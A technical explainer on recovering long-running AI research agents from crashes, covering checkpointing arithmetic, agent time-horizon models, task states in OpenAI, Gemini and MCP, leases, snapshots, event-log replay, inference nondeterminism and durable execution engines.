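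The recovery code can also invalidate a cache that hasn't expired. A cached prompt is reusable only up to the first change, so a harness that puts "resumed at 14:32" at the top of the prompt makes the model reprocess everything after it. Changing the tool definitions or summarising old messages has a similar effect. The harness should add any recovery notice at the end of the prompt.

Findings can go out of date during a long interruption. If the battery run stops on Monday and resumes on Thursday, the rules for three countries may date from Monday and those for the other three from Thursday. The manager can limit this problem by recording when the agent read each page and reopening the pages the conclusions depend on. This is much less work than a restart, unless nearly all the material changes daily, as share prices do.

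### Interruptions and wrong answers

The restart and checkpoint formulas cover only interruptions, because a step with a mistake in it still counts as done. Saving more often doesn't help, because if nobody discovers the false note about Japan until step 110, every checkpoint since step 30 contains it. Saxena and colleagues describe the same problem with hardware faults that go unnoticed for longer than the checkpoint interval, and advise keeping more than one checkpoint.

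Similar arithmetic applies to mistakes that a program can detect. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that checks the agent's progress every k steps and goes back to the last accepted point if the check fails. If a check takes c times as much work as a step and each step is wrong with probability ε, the best k is roughly √(c/ε). The factor of 2 from Young's rule disappears because the check comes at the end of the segment, so a mistake wastes the whole segment instead of half on average.

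The decision rule was tested on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where 4.9% of steps went wrong and a check took 0.874 times as much work as a step. The rule selected a check every 4 steps and predicted that each chain would take as much work as 25.2 steps, which matched the measured figure. With these checks, 99 of 100 chains ended correctly, compared with 51 of 100 in a separate set without checks. But the checker was a program that could compute the right answer itself, and no such program exists for comparing recycling laws.

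METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gave agents 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and rated each task by how long it takes a person. Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. METR summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had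 measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fits a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is lower. Estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, which would raise the success rate at twice the 50% horizon from 25% to 35%. For people, k was about 0.37. Equally plausible curves gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20.

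The falling hazard may be an illusion, though. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve. Among long tasks, the successes come mostly from the easy ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than it would for any single task.

Zhao separates the two explanations using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the two one-hour successes should be more likely. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also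 assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one, which can't be confirmed from these data. The constant half-life is therefore still a reasonable first approximation, but a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

Crash recovery hardly affects this curve because the curve mainly measures whether finished work is right. Zhao's main analysis leaves out runs with fatal errors, and including them changes the results for the strongest models very little. Suppose an agent gets a two-hour task right half the time when it finishes, but 30% of its runs crash. Without recovery, it delivers a correct result 35% of the time. A perfect task manager would raise that to 50%, and raising it further would require making fewer mistakes or having a way to catch them.

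### When to start again

In the table, resuming a 10-step run saves only half a step on average, which hardly justifies the code to save and restore state. Longer runs can also restart if their steps are cheap and nobody is waiting for the result. But restarting is unsafe if a discarded step changed something outside the run, as placing the dataset order does. Resuming can repeat such a step too, so AWS's *Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* advises developers to make every step safe to repeat before they add checkpoints.

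Restarting can also pay if it makes a correct result more likely. A failed call that stays in the history can lead the model to repeat it, whereas a restarted run begins with a clean history. Panigrahy and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let S be the work already spent when the failure occurs and E the cost of a full run. Restarting costs S + E in total and succeeds with probability p_R. Resuming costs E, if it needs only the unfinished work, and succeeds with probability p_K. Per correct result, restarting is cheaper when

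S < (p_R/p_K − 1) × E.

If a restarted 120-step run succeeds 90% of the time and a resumed one 75%, restarting is better for failures up to step 24. On the main model tested, restarting did use less energy per correct result after early failures, and resuming used less after late ones.

A false premise at the start can justify a restart even late in a run. Suppose the planner took "battery recycling" to mean car batteries when the client makes phones, and the consultant notices at step 90. All six subagents have researched the wrong rules, so little of their work is worth resuming. If the mistake affects only the Japanese findings, the manager can restart the subagent that produced them and keep the other five.

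## Running the task apart from the user's request

A task manager can resume or restart a run only if it keeps a record of the run separately from the user's connection and the worker. The record begins when the manager accepts the request and ends with a final state such as "completed" or "failed". In between, it has to show which worker, if any, is responsible for the run.

### From request to final state

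When the consultant submits the battery question, the server saves a new record to its database with an identifier, the text of the question and the state "queued", and then returns the identifier. If it returned the identifier first and crashed before saving the record, the consultant would have an identifier for a run that doesn't exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The specification of *Tasks*, its extension for tool calls that take too long to answer at once, requires the server to save the record first.

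The run waits in the queue until a worker is free. The worker claims the run with a single database operation, which changes its state to "running" only if the state is still "queued". If two workers try to claim the run at the same moment, one succeeds and the other takes the next run. The worker that claimed the run records each step as it finishes, saves the report and sets a final state, and the manager notifies the consultant.

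The table compares a general scheme with three interfaces in use in late 2026: OpenAI's background mode for long model responses, the Gemini interface that also runs Deep Research (described in Google's *Background execution*), and MCP.

| State | Allowed next states | OpenAI | Gemini | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued (no worker yet) | Running, failed, cancelled | queued | no separate state | no separate state |
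| Running | Waiting, completed, failed, cancelled, or queued again if the worker dies | in_progress | in_progress | working |
| Waiting for input | Running, failed, cancelled | no separate state | requires_action | input_required |
| Completed | None | completed | completed | completed |
| Failed | None | failed | failed | failed |
| Cancelled | None | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled |

OpenAI has one more ending, "incomplete", for interrupted responses.

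Once a task has ended, its state must not change. If the consultant presses "cancel" a second after the worker saves the report, and the cancellation overwrites the state, the finished report disappears from view. The C# guide to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* therefore requires the database code to ignore any change to a task that has already ended.

Under MCP, a tool call that returns an error message counts as "completed", and "failed" covers only errors in the protocol itself. Google, by contrast, lists tool failures and rate limits among the causes of a "failed" run. A harness that treats every completed MCP task as a success could pass an error message to the planner as a finding. None of these states reveals a silent error, such as the Japanese draft that a subagent recorded as law.

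MCP has changed how a task waits for an answer from the user. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes the experimental version of November 2025. When a tool needed an answer, the client had to stop polling and hold a connection open until it had dealt with the question, which asynchronous tasks are supposed to avoid. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) moved tasks into an extension. The client now receives the question in the reply to an ordinary poll and sends the answer as a separate request whenever it is ready.

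The revision also removed the command that listed a client's tasks. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server has no natural way to tell which tasks a client is allowed to see. A client that loses a task's identifier therefore can't use the protocol to look it up. The overview of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* advises developers to save identifiers where they will survive a crash.

### Collecting the result

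Polling is the simplest way to learn that a run has finished. Google's first Deep Research example polls every ten seconds. At that rate, the 52-minute battery run would take 312 requests, nearly all of which would return "in progress". MCP lets the server suggest an interval and limit clients that poll more often. Polling is wasteful but robust, because a client that crashes can restart and continue with the same identifier.

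A polling loop needs to handle every state a run can be in. The first example in Google's guide to Deep Research stops only at "completed" or "failed", so code copied from it would poll forever if the run were cancelled. The Python example in *Background execution* avoids this by polling only while the state is "in progress", but it prints "Finished" even when the run is waiting for input.

With a webhook, the developer registers a web address and the service sends a message there when the run ends. OpenAI's message contains the response's identifier, which the developer's program uses to fetch the text. If the program doesn't acknowledge the message within a few seconds, OpenAI tries again at growing intervals for up to 72 hours. It may occasionally deliver the same message twice. If the message triggers the email to the consultant's client, a duplicate would send the email again, so the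 program should record each message's identifier and ignore repeats. It should also check each message's signature, since anyone who discovers the address could send a false notice.

Webhooks can fail without the developer noticing. According to an answer in the OpenAI forum thread *Need more info about webhooks*, OpenAI provides no delivery logs, so developers should also poll background jobs. For projects with zero data retention, OpenAI stores a background response for only about ten minutes, so a webhook that arrives an hour late may refer to a deleted result. A sensible arrangement is to rely on the webhook for speed and poll every few minutes in case it never arrives. Google's *Gemini Webhooks API* also has a message for runs that need input, which is useful when a run might otherwise wait all night for an answer.

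A stream delivers progress as it happens. The service numbers or labels each event, and the client saves the last label it received as a cursor. If the connection breaks, the client sends the cursor and gets only the later events. With OpenAI, for example, a client that has received event 42 requests everything after 42. Messages that only keep the connection alive are numbered separately, so the client must not save their numbers as its cursor. Reconnecting is routine for long runs. Google's Deep Research guide mentions a 600-second connection timeout, which would interrupt the battery run five times.

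It is safer for the client to store an event's text before saving the cursor. A crash between the two steps then makes the text arrive twice, but the client can recognise the repeated label and drop the copy. If the client saves the cursor first, the same crash loses the text.

An open stream doesn't prove that a run is still running. In *Streaming Resume broken on Interactions API*, a developer reports that after reconnecting to Deep Research runs, they received the first two events again and then nothing, even when the connection stayed open for a day. The example request contained no cursor because the developer expected a replay from the beginning. A client that also polled the run's state and limited how long it waited for the next event would at least detect the problem.

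### Noticing a dead worker

A crashed worker can't report its own crash, so the usual solution is to give each worker a lease, a claim on the run that expires unless the worker renews it. The renewals are called heartbeats. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and the worker renews it every 20. If the machine fails at step 70, the lease expires 40 to 60 seconds later. The manager then returns the run to the queue, and another worker continues from the saved state.

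With a shorter lease, the task manager detects dead workers sooner but also mistakes more live workers for dead ones, since a brief network fault can delay a few heartbeats. Research agents have little reason to use a very short lease, because a one-minute delay hardly matters in a 52-minute run and often leaves time to reread the history before a five-minute prompt cache expires.

One model call may take several minutes, which is too long to wait between heartbeats, so programmers usually have a separate part of the worker's program send them. These heartbeats show only that the process is running. They can continue while the step itself is stuck, for example on a website that accepts a connection and never replies.

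Each step needs a deadline, perhaps one minute for a search and ten for a long model call. The whole run needs one too, since an agent can keep repeating steps while meeting every step deadline. Google limits Deep Research to 60 minutes and expects most tasks to finish within 20. MCP tasks can have a time-to-live, after which the client may abandon the task and the server may mark it as failed. The run deadline should start when the manager accepts the request, and the manager should enforce it. If the worker enforced it, a run that never got a worker would never time out.

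The manager should also count how many times it reassigns a run and stop at a set limit. Otherwise, a run that opens a PDF large enough to exhaust a worker's memory could crash one worker after another.

Leases can result in two workers executing the same run, because a frozen worker looks the same as a dead one to the manager. For example, worker A claims the battery run, and then its machine freezes for 90 seconds. The lease expires, and the manager gives the run to worker B. When A's machine recovers, its program continues from the next line of code, with nothing in its memory to show that time has passed. A and B may then overwrite each other's results.

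Even if A checks its lease before each write, it can freeze between the check and the write. The manager therefore gives each lease a number, called a fencing token, and increases it each time it assigns the run, so A has lease 7 and B has lease 8. Every write includes the number, and the database rejects any write whose number is lower than the latest one issued. When A's late result arrives with a 7, the database rejects it.

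The lease number protects only systems that check it. The manager's own database does, but the company selling the recycling dataset doesn't know about lease 7 and would accept an order from each worker. To prevent a duplicate order, both workers must send the same idempotency key, which the seller can recognise.

### Gemini runs that never finished

The forum complaint *Gemini Deep Research Interactions stuck in in_progress after May 26 schema migration* illustrates what can happen when these mechanisms fail. The developer's bot, which writes reports on prediction-market events, had completed more than 300 runs before Google changed the format of its step records on 26 May 2026. Afterwards, the developer reports, some runs were stuck for hours. They never got past the user's input, so the developer suspected that no worker had started on them. The status doesn't show whether one had, because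 Gemini has no separate "queued" state.

The report's evidence is weaker than its summary suggests. The runs it lists as stuck had been waiting 5 to 31 minutes, all within Google's 60-minute limit. Still, it is hard to see why "What is 2+2?" should produce nothing in ten minutes when another test run finished in 2.3 minutes. The same prompts did better with streaming on, with 8 of 10 runs completing, and the developer wondered whether streamed runs used a different queue.

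The report also appears in an older thread, *Deep Research jobs are getting stuck in_progress and never finishing*, where no one had answered it as of late November 2026. Earlier in that thread, people who were apparently Google staff promised to look into the problem and later asked whether it persisted with the latest agents. A user replied that it did.

A case from March seems to have failed at a later point. In *Deep Research API*, a developer using Deep Research to check business partners received four or five summaries of the agent's reasoning before the stream stopped producing output. The run remained "in progress". The same prompt about a different company finished in 521 seconds, so the developer suspected a content filter. A respondent called philschmid, who appears to work for Google, couldn't reproduce the fault and asked for details by email. Other users then reported similar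 trouble, including one whose share of stuck runs had risen from one in 20 to all of them.

The run deadline may not have worked either. On 31 March, *Deep Research Agent is `in_progress` for >1h (potentially indefinitively)* (2026) quoted an earlier comment that a run should fail when it reaches the 60-minute limit. Three of the runs it describes had passed an hour without failing.

These threads can't show how common such failures are, but they show why a client needs its own deadline. One developer in the older thread polls every ten seconds, stops after an hour and can return to an existing run by its identifier. The C# library for MCP has a narrower safeguard. It requests cancellation and reports an error if a task is still waiting for input after 60 consecutive polls, even though the client has answered every question.

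A run continues after the client stops polling. A client that abandons a run after an hour and starts another may be charged for both, so it should request cancellation before starting the new run and check the old identifier once more before using the new result.

### Anthropic's Research system

Within a run, the planner assigns work to subagents, waits and collects the results, much as the user does with the task manager. Any subagent may fail to return, so the system can treat each assignment as a small run with its own state, lease and deadline. The shared record then lists every assignment, the subagent responsible for it and the location of its findings. If each subagent writes only to its own entry and only the planner changes the plan, they cannot overwrite each other's work.

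Anthropic described its Research system in June 2025. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, judges what it has found, refines its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these findings and either creates more subagents or ends the research. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. For large outputs, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work in files and send the lead agent only a reference, since details tend to get lost when one model summarises another's work.

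On an internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. Running subagents in parallel, each making at least three tool calls at once, also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

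In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Some of the 90.2% gain may come from those extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic gives no result for a single agent allowed as many tokens as the team. It argues that separate context windows make the extra tokens usable, which is plausible for compiling a list of companies but probably less so for a question where each finding depends on the last.

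Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. So Anthropic had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules to the prompt for how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

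Software updates were also difficult because at any moment some agents were in the middle of a run. To avoid breaking those runs, Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic over gradually.

### Waiting for every subagent or acting on each result

In June 2025, Anthropic's lead agent ran subagents synchronously, waiting for each set to finish before continuing. This kept coordination simple, but the lead agent couldn't redirect a subagent partway through, subagents couldn't coordinate with one another, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

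The battery run illustrates the delay caused by running subagents in rounds. Its six countries take 102 steps, at a minute per step, and three subagents can run at once. If every country takes 17 minutes, two rounds last 34 minutes and no subagent sits idle. Now suppose Germany takes 12 minutes, Britain 14, Japan 30, South Korea 10, China 25 and the United States 11. The total is still 102 steps, but the two rounds now last 55 minutes, because the first takes 30 minutes for Japan and the second takes 25 for China. If the manager instead starts the next country as soon as any subagent finishes, the research takes 39 minutes.

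That saving comes from scheduling alone. The planner can still wait for all six findings before deciding anything, so for a task like this one, continuous scheduling with a planner that waits is probably the best choice. Each subagent needs a deadline either way. Without one, a subagent that never returns will block the report, even though the planner could have delivered findings for five countries and marked the sixth as missing.

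A fully asynchronous planner acts on each result as it arrives. In minute 12, the German subagent might report that the rules on exported batteries matter more than expected, and the planner could tell the others to look for similar rules. This would help the Japanese and Chinese subagents, but the British one has only two minutes left, so the planner has to decide whether to extend its assignment. The planner also has to track which subagents have received the new instruction, or the final table will compare exports for only some countries.

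Anthropic named three difficulties with asynchronous work: coordinating results, keeping state consistent and stopping errors from spreading between subagents. Recovery is also harder, because there may never be a moment when no subagent is active. A synchronous run pauses between rounds, and the manager then needs to save only the plan and the finished findings. The record of an asynchronous run must also include the order in which results arrived, because the planner's decisions depended on it.

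Anthropic expected the gains to justify this complexity as models improved, though at the time it considered agents poor at coordinating in real time. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were coordinating in real time on the Navier–Stokes problem, which has many dependencies. In 2025, Anthropic had considered that kind of task unsuitable for teams of agents. But this was a single project with no synchronous version for comparison, so it doesn't show how large the gain was.

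Srinivasan and colleagues found with group chats that more communication doesn't guarantee more checking. It can also spread a mistake sooner. A synchronous planner receives the false note about Japan with the round's other findings and can check them all before using any. By then, an asynchronous planner may already have told the subagents for China and the United States to compare their rules with a Japanese law that doesn't exist.

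## Saving the state of a run

When a lease expires and a second worker takes over, it has only what the first one saved. Suppose the first worker crashes during step 73 of the battery run, a search by the South Korean subagent. The planner finished its plan at step 5 and ordered the dataset at step 6. The subagents for Germany, Britain and Japan completed their findings by step 57, and the subagents for South Korea, China and the United States have each taken five steps since then.

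### What there is to save

| Part of the state | In the battery run at step 73 | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The messages of the planner and the six subagents | The full text, in order |
| Plan | Six countries, three of them still open | A list outside the model |
| Results so far | Findings for three countries, rough notes on the others | The text, with sources and dates |
| Files and processes | Downloaded PDFs, and a Python program with a table in its memory | A copy of the disk and, if necessary, the memory |
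| Pending calls | The South Korean search, sent but not answered | A record of each call, written before the harness sends it |
| Approvals | The consultant's consent to pay for the dataset | Who approved which exact action, and whether the agent has used the approval |
| Facts held by outside services | Whether the seller has charged the card | The seller's last answer and its date |

The conversation, the plan and the findings are text, so any database can hold them. Approvals are trickier, because an old copy of the state may contain a permission that the agent has since used or the user has withdrawn. Khan cites earlier work that lists "authority resurrection" among the attacks that become possible when software restores an agent.

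A saved copy of a run can't show the current state of an outside service. For example, a seller may have cancelled an order since its last message, so the worker that resumes the run has to check the order's status again. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services confirm when an action has taken lasting effect, not just that they have accepted the request.

The parts of the saved state also have to be consistent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide, warns that a harness that spreads its state across a database record, a file and its own memory can end up with three different versions after a crash. It recommends keeping one log and rebuilding the rest of the state from it.

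### Continuing from a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment. Suppose the harness takes one after each round of subagents finishes. After the crash, the new worker loads the newest complete snapshot, from step 57. This gives it the plan, the order confirmation and the findings for three countries, but nothing from the 15 steps that followed. It restarts the other three subagents from the beginning, and they need about five minutes to catch up because they work in parallel. They may find different pages this time, which does no harm as long as they only read.

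Taking snapshots more often reduces the work an agent has to repeat after an error. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, can save an agent's state every three turns and restore the latest snapshot when it retries a test.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, divides an agent's work into nodes. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph takes a snapshot after every "super-step", a stage in which it runs one node or several in parallel. It also stores each node's result as soon as that node finishes. If each subagent were a node and the Chinese subagent had finished before the crash, its findings would survive and only the other two would start again. But at step 73 none of the subagents has finished, so all three would start again unless the developer had arranged to save the steps inside each node.

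A crash can also interrupt a save, so the harness should write each new snapshot beside the old one and mark it as usable only when it is complete.

### Replaying an event log

With an event log, the harness appends a record of every step and never changes earlier records. *AgentRewind* (2026) gives a typical format. The record of a model call contains the messages sent, the settings, the descriptions of the available tools and the model's response. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments, the returned value and any error. Each record also has a fingerprint of the step's input. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* advises recording a call with side effects before the tool runs, and recording each result before the user sees it. A crash can leave the last line of the log half-written, so the recovery code has to tolerate that.

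After the crash at step 73, the new worker starts the program again from its first line. When the program requests the planner's first model call, the software that manages the log returns the recorded response without contacting the model. At step 6 the program tries to order the dataset and receives the old confirmation, and nothing is sent to the seller. The worker replays steps 7 to 72 in the same way, usually within seconds, because it only reads from a database. By then the program's variables have the same values as before the crash. Step 73 has no recorded result, so the worker carries it out, and the run continues normally.

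Replay can still lead to a duplicate order because, as *L3M* (2026) explains, acting and recording the result are separate operations, and a crash can happen between them.

Replay works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order each time. For example, a rule in the harness might skip the second round of countries if more than 40 minutes have passed. The original run reaches that point in minute 23 and starts the second round. During a replay two hours later, the program reads the clock, skips the second round and starts comparing three countries, but the next record in the log is a search about South Korea. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, Temporal compares the steps a program requests during replay with those in its history and can't continue if they differ. The programmer can avoid the problem by recording the clock reading as a step,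 so that replay returns the original time. The programmer also needs to record random numbers and the order in which parallel results arrive.

Because an agent's state is mostly a list of messages, some harnesses restore it without rerunning the whole program. *L3M* rebuilds what the model sees by reading the log from the beginning and adding each event. To return to an earlier point, it stops reading there. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent made of separate behaviours that read and change a shared graph. The code that interprets the log must still be deterministic, but this is easier to guarantee for a short function than for an entire program.

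### Why the model must not answer again

During replay, the worker has to take every model response from the log. If it asked the model for a new plan, the model might divide the question by topic instead of by country. The program would then assign a subagent to recycling targets, and the recorded searches about Germany would no longer match the plan.

Developers can't reliably make the model repeat its earlier output instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software normally picks a token at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the same prompt often still produces different text because the scores themselves vary slightly.

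The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

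A model computes its scores from a huge number of such sums. To save time, the server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the chip divides its sums differently depending on the batch's size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how this can change the order of the additions each time the same request is run. The differences are usually too small to matter. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can switch which one scores higher. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may change too.

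*The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts how Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that the unpredictable timing of parallel operations within the chip does not fully explain the variation, although many engineers used to think it did. The individual routines can give identical results for an identical batch, but a user cannot control which other requests are in the batch. In a passage of their post that Willison quotes, they add that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

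In the lab's test, summarised in course slides from UNC Charlotte, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. When they used routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. But these routines make a model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the overhead at about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Even with identical outputs, an agent would have to wait and pay for every regenerated response, whereas reading the old one from a log takes almost no time or money.

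### From database logs to durable execution engines

Both methods are much older than language models. Databases have used logs since the 1970s. Before a database changes its data, it appends a description of the change to a log on disk. After a crash, it reads the log, repeats the changes from completed transactions and reverses those from unfinished ones.

Researchers in distributed computing later extended this to running programs, under the name rollback recovery. The simplest version restores a snapshot and repeats the work done since it was taken. A more refined version also logs outside events, such as the arrival of a message. Many programs behave predictably between these events, so the system can load an old snapshot and use the log to replay the program up to the moment it failed. For an agent, the outside events are mainly model responses and tool results.

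Durable execution engines made this available to ordinary programmers. In Temporal, a programmer writes the sequence of steps as a "workflow", which must be deterministic, and puts everything that interacts with the outside world into "activities", whose results the engine records. Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions divides programs similarly. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a proof about Durable Functions that, for deterministic programs, recovery by replay matches an idealised system in which nothing fails.

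Not every engine replays code. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) groups Temporal and Durable Functions with DBOS, which keeps workflow state in a database, and AWS Step Functions, which uses a predefined graph.

*LogAct* (2026) argues that engines like Temporal are a poor fit for agents because they are built for a predefined sequence of steps, while a model chooses its next step as it goes. This objection seems too strong. The loop around the model is ordinary code that sends the history to the model, carries out the tool calls it requests and repeats, and the engine can record the model's choice like any other result. Temporal's *Deep Agents integration* works this way, running every model call and every outside tool call as an activity and the agent's loop as replayable code. *LogAct* is more convincing when it argues that engines rely on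 programmers to define in advance how to undo each action, since an agent may run commands nobody anticipated.

### Whether framework checkpoints are durable execution

Agent frameworks now offer recovery too, but companies that sell engines dispute whether it counts as durable execution. LangChain's *Durable execution* tells developers who use LangGraph with a checkpointer, the component that saves snapshots, that they "already have durable execution enabled". Their objections include Schneider's *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* (2026), written for Diagrid, and van Dongen's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (2026), written for Restate.

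One of van Dongen's complaints is that a snapshot doesn't show how far the code got after it. If a tool calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database, and the process dies after the email, the framework runs all three again. For this case, LangChain's documentation advises developers to wrap each such operation in a "task", whose saved result LangGraph reuses on resuming. This takes some care, but an engine also relies on the programmer to mark the steps.

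Van Dongen also describes a planner with ten researchers working in parallel, where one failure often makes some or all of them repeat their work. LangGraph prevents much of that repetition by storing node results. As Schneider acknowledges, Google's Agent Development Kit does something similar by keeping every event, reusing completed tool results and running only the unfinished subagents. CrewAI, by contrast, doesn't use its saved state to skip completed steps, Schneider reports, so developers have to write that logic themselves.

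The critics have a stronger argument about who starts the recovery. A library runs inside the process that crashes, so it can't detect the crash or restart itself. LangChain's instructions for continuing after an error begin with the developer's program calling the agent again. Schneider adds that LangGraph has nothing to stop two processes from trying to resume the same run at once. An engine provides leases, retries and timers as well as the saved state.

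LangChain offers a separate server for this purpose. LangChain's *Conceptual Guide* says the server gives a crashed worker's run to another worker, but Diagrid's *Durable Execution* says it does not add automatic failure detection and recovery. Both companies have a product to sell, but a developer can check LangChain's claim by killing a worker in the middle of a run.

LangChain's documentation describes three modes for saving snapshots in LangGraph. "Exit" saves only when the run stops, so a crash loses the whole run. "Async" saves while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing a snapshot. "Sync" is the safest mode. In Python, it finishes saving before the next step starts, but in JavaScript the next step can start first, so a crash may still lose recent snapshots.

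In JavaScript, a run that crashes before its first snapshot reaches storage looks like one that never started, regardless of the mode. LangChain advises developers who need to tell them apart to record accepted requests in their own database.

LangGraph can provide durable execution in the sense that a crashed run can continue without repeating its recorded steps, at least in Python with "sync" and properly wrapped operations. However, the library alone can't continue the run without someone's intervention. Developers who need automatic recovery can run LangGraph on an engine, as Temporal's integration allows.

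### Managed Agents

Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs agents for other companies. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* described how the company had redesigned the service around an event log. Originally, the harness, the record of the run (the "session") and the files the agent worked on were all in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped data or the container had gone offline. To find out, they had to open the container, which often also held customers' data.

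Anthropic then separated the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session became an append-only log in its own storage. The harness became stateless, so it keeps nothing it would need after a crash. The sandbox, where the model runs code and edits files, became a tool that the harness calls over a simple interface.

If the sandbox fails, the harness treats this as a failed tool call and passes the error to the model. If the model retries the call, the harness sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the harness fails, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and continues from the last event. In the battery run, a new harness would find the results of the first 72 steps in the log, and the South Korean subagent could continue from there. Anthropic doesn't explain how the new harness treats a call that has no recorded result, such as the interrupted search.

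A new sandbox made from a recipe doesn't contain the files from the old one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) says that the service stores the sandbox's state and saves its container when a session goes idle. If a container dies mid-task, the agent probably loses the files it has changed since the last save, even though the log still describes the changes.

Recovery depends entirely on the log, and Anthropic doesn't discuss what would happen if the log failed. *Four conditions* points out that the recovery system runs within one operator's infrastructure, which can also fail.

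The redesign also cut the median time to the first token by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%, because the model no longer has to wait for a container before it starts. Previously, even sessions that never needed a container waited for one.

### Snapshots of the whole machine

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's recovery depends on saving its whole machine. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, crashed each run once at a random point and let the model continue. With only the conversation restored, the model solved 28% of the tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this only to 34%, because many tasks also depended on programs running in the background. Restarting each task from the beginning solved all of them but took 1.55 times as long as a run without a crash.

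Saving the whole machine after every turn solves this problem but slows agents down when many share a server. With 96 agents on one machine, the snapshots competed for the disk. Claude Code's tasks took 3.78 times as long as they would have with no crash and no snapshots, which was slower than starting again.

Wu and colleagues' system, also called Crab, saves only what a turn has changed. It monitors the operating system and checks after each turn whether any file or running program is different. The agent's commands aren't a reliable guide, since a command that runs a script may change anything or nothing. In a hand-checked sample of 2,063 turns, Crab missed no changes. Depending on the agent, 70% to 87% of turns needed no snapshot. For the rest, Crab takes the snapshot while the model generates its next response, and holds back the response until the snapshot is finished.

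In the main test, Crab recovered correctly on every task and took at most 1.9% longer than a run without crashes. Restoring the files and conversation alone was enough for all the code-repair tasks, but for only 28% to 42% of the command-line tasks. The test replayed recorded model responses, so it shows that Crab restored the machine correctly, but not that a live model would always have finished the task.

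Crab uses a log as well as snapshots. If the agent's own program runs inside the sandbox, Crab leaves it out of most snapshots because its memory changes on every turn. After a restore, the program may be a turn behind the files. Suppose turn 2 writes "a" to a file and turn 3 adds "b". If the restored program has reached only turn 2 but the file already contains "ab", repeating turn 3 would give "abb". Crab prevents this by returning the logged responses, without repeating the actions, until the program has caught up.

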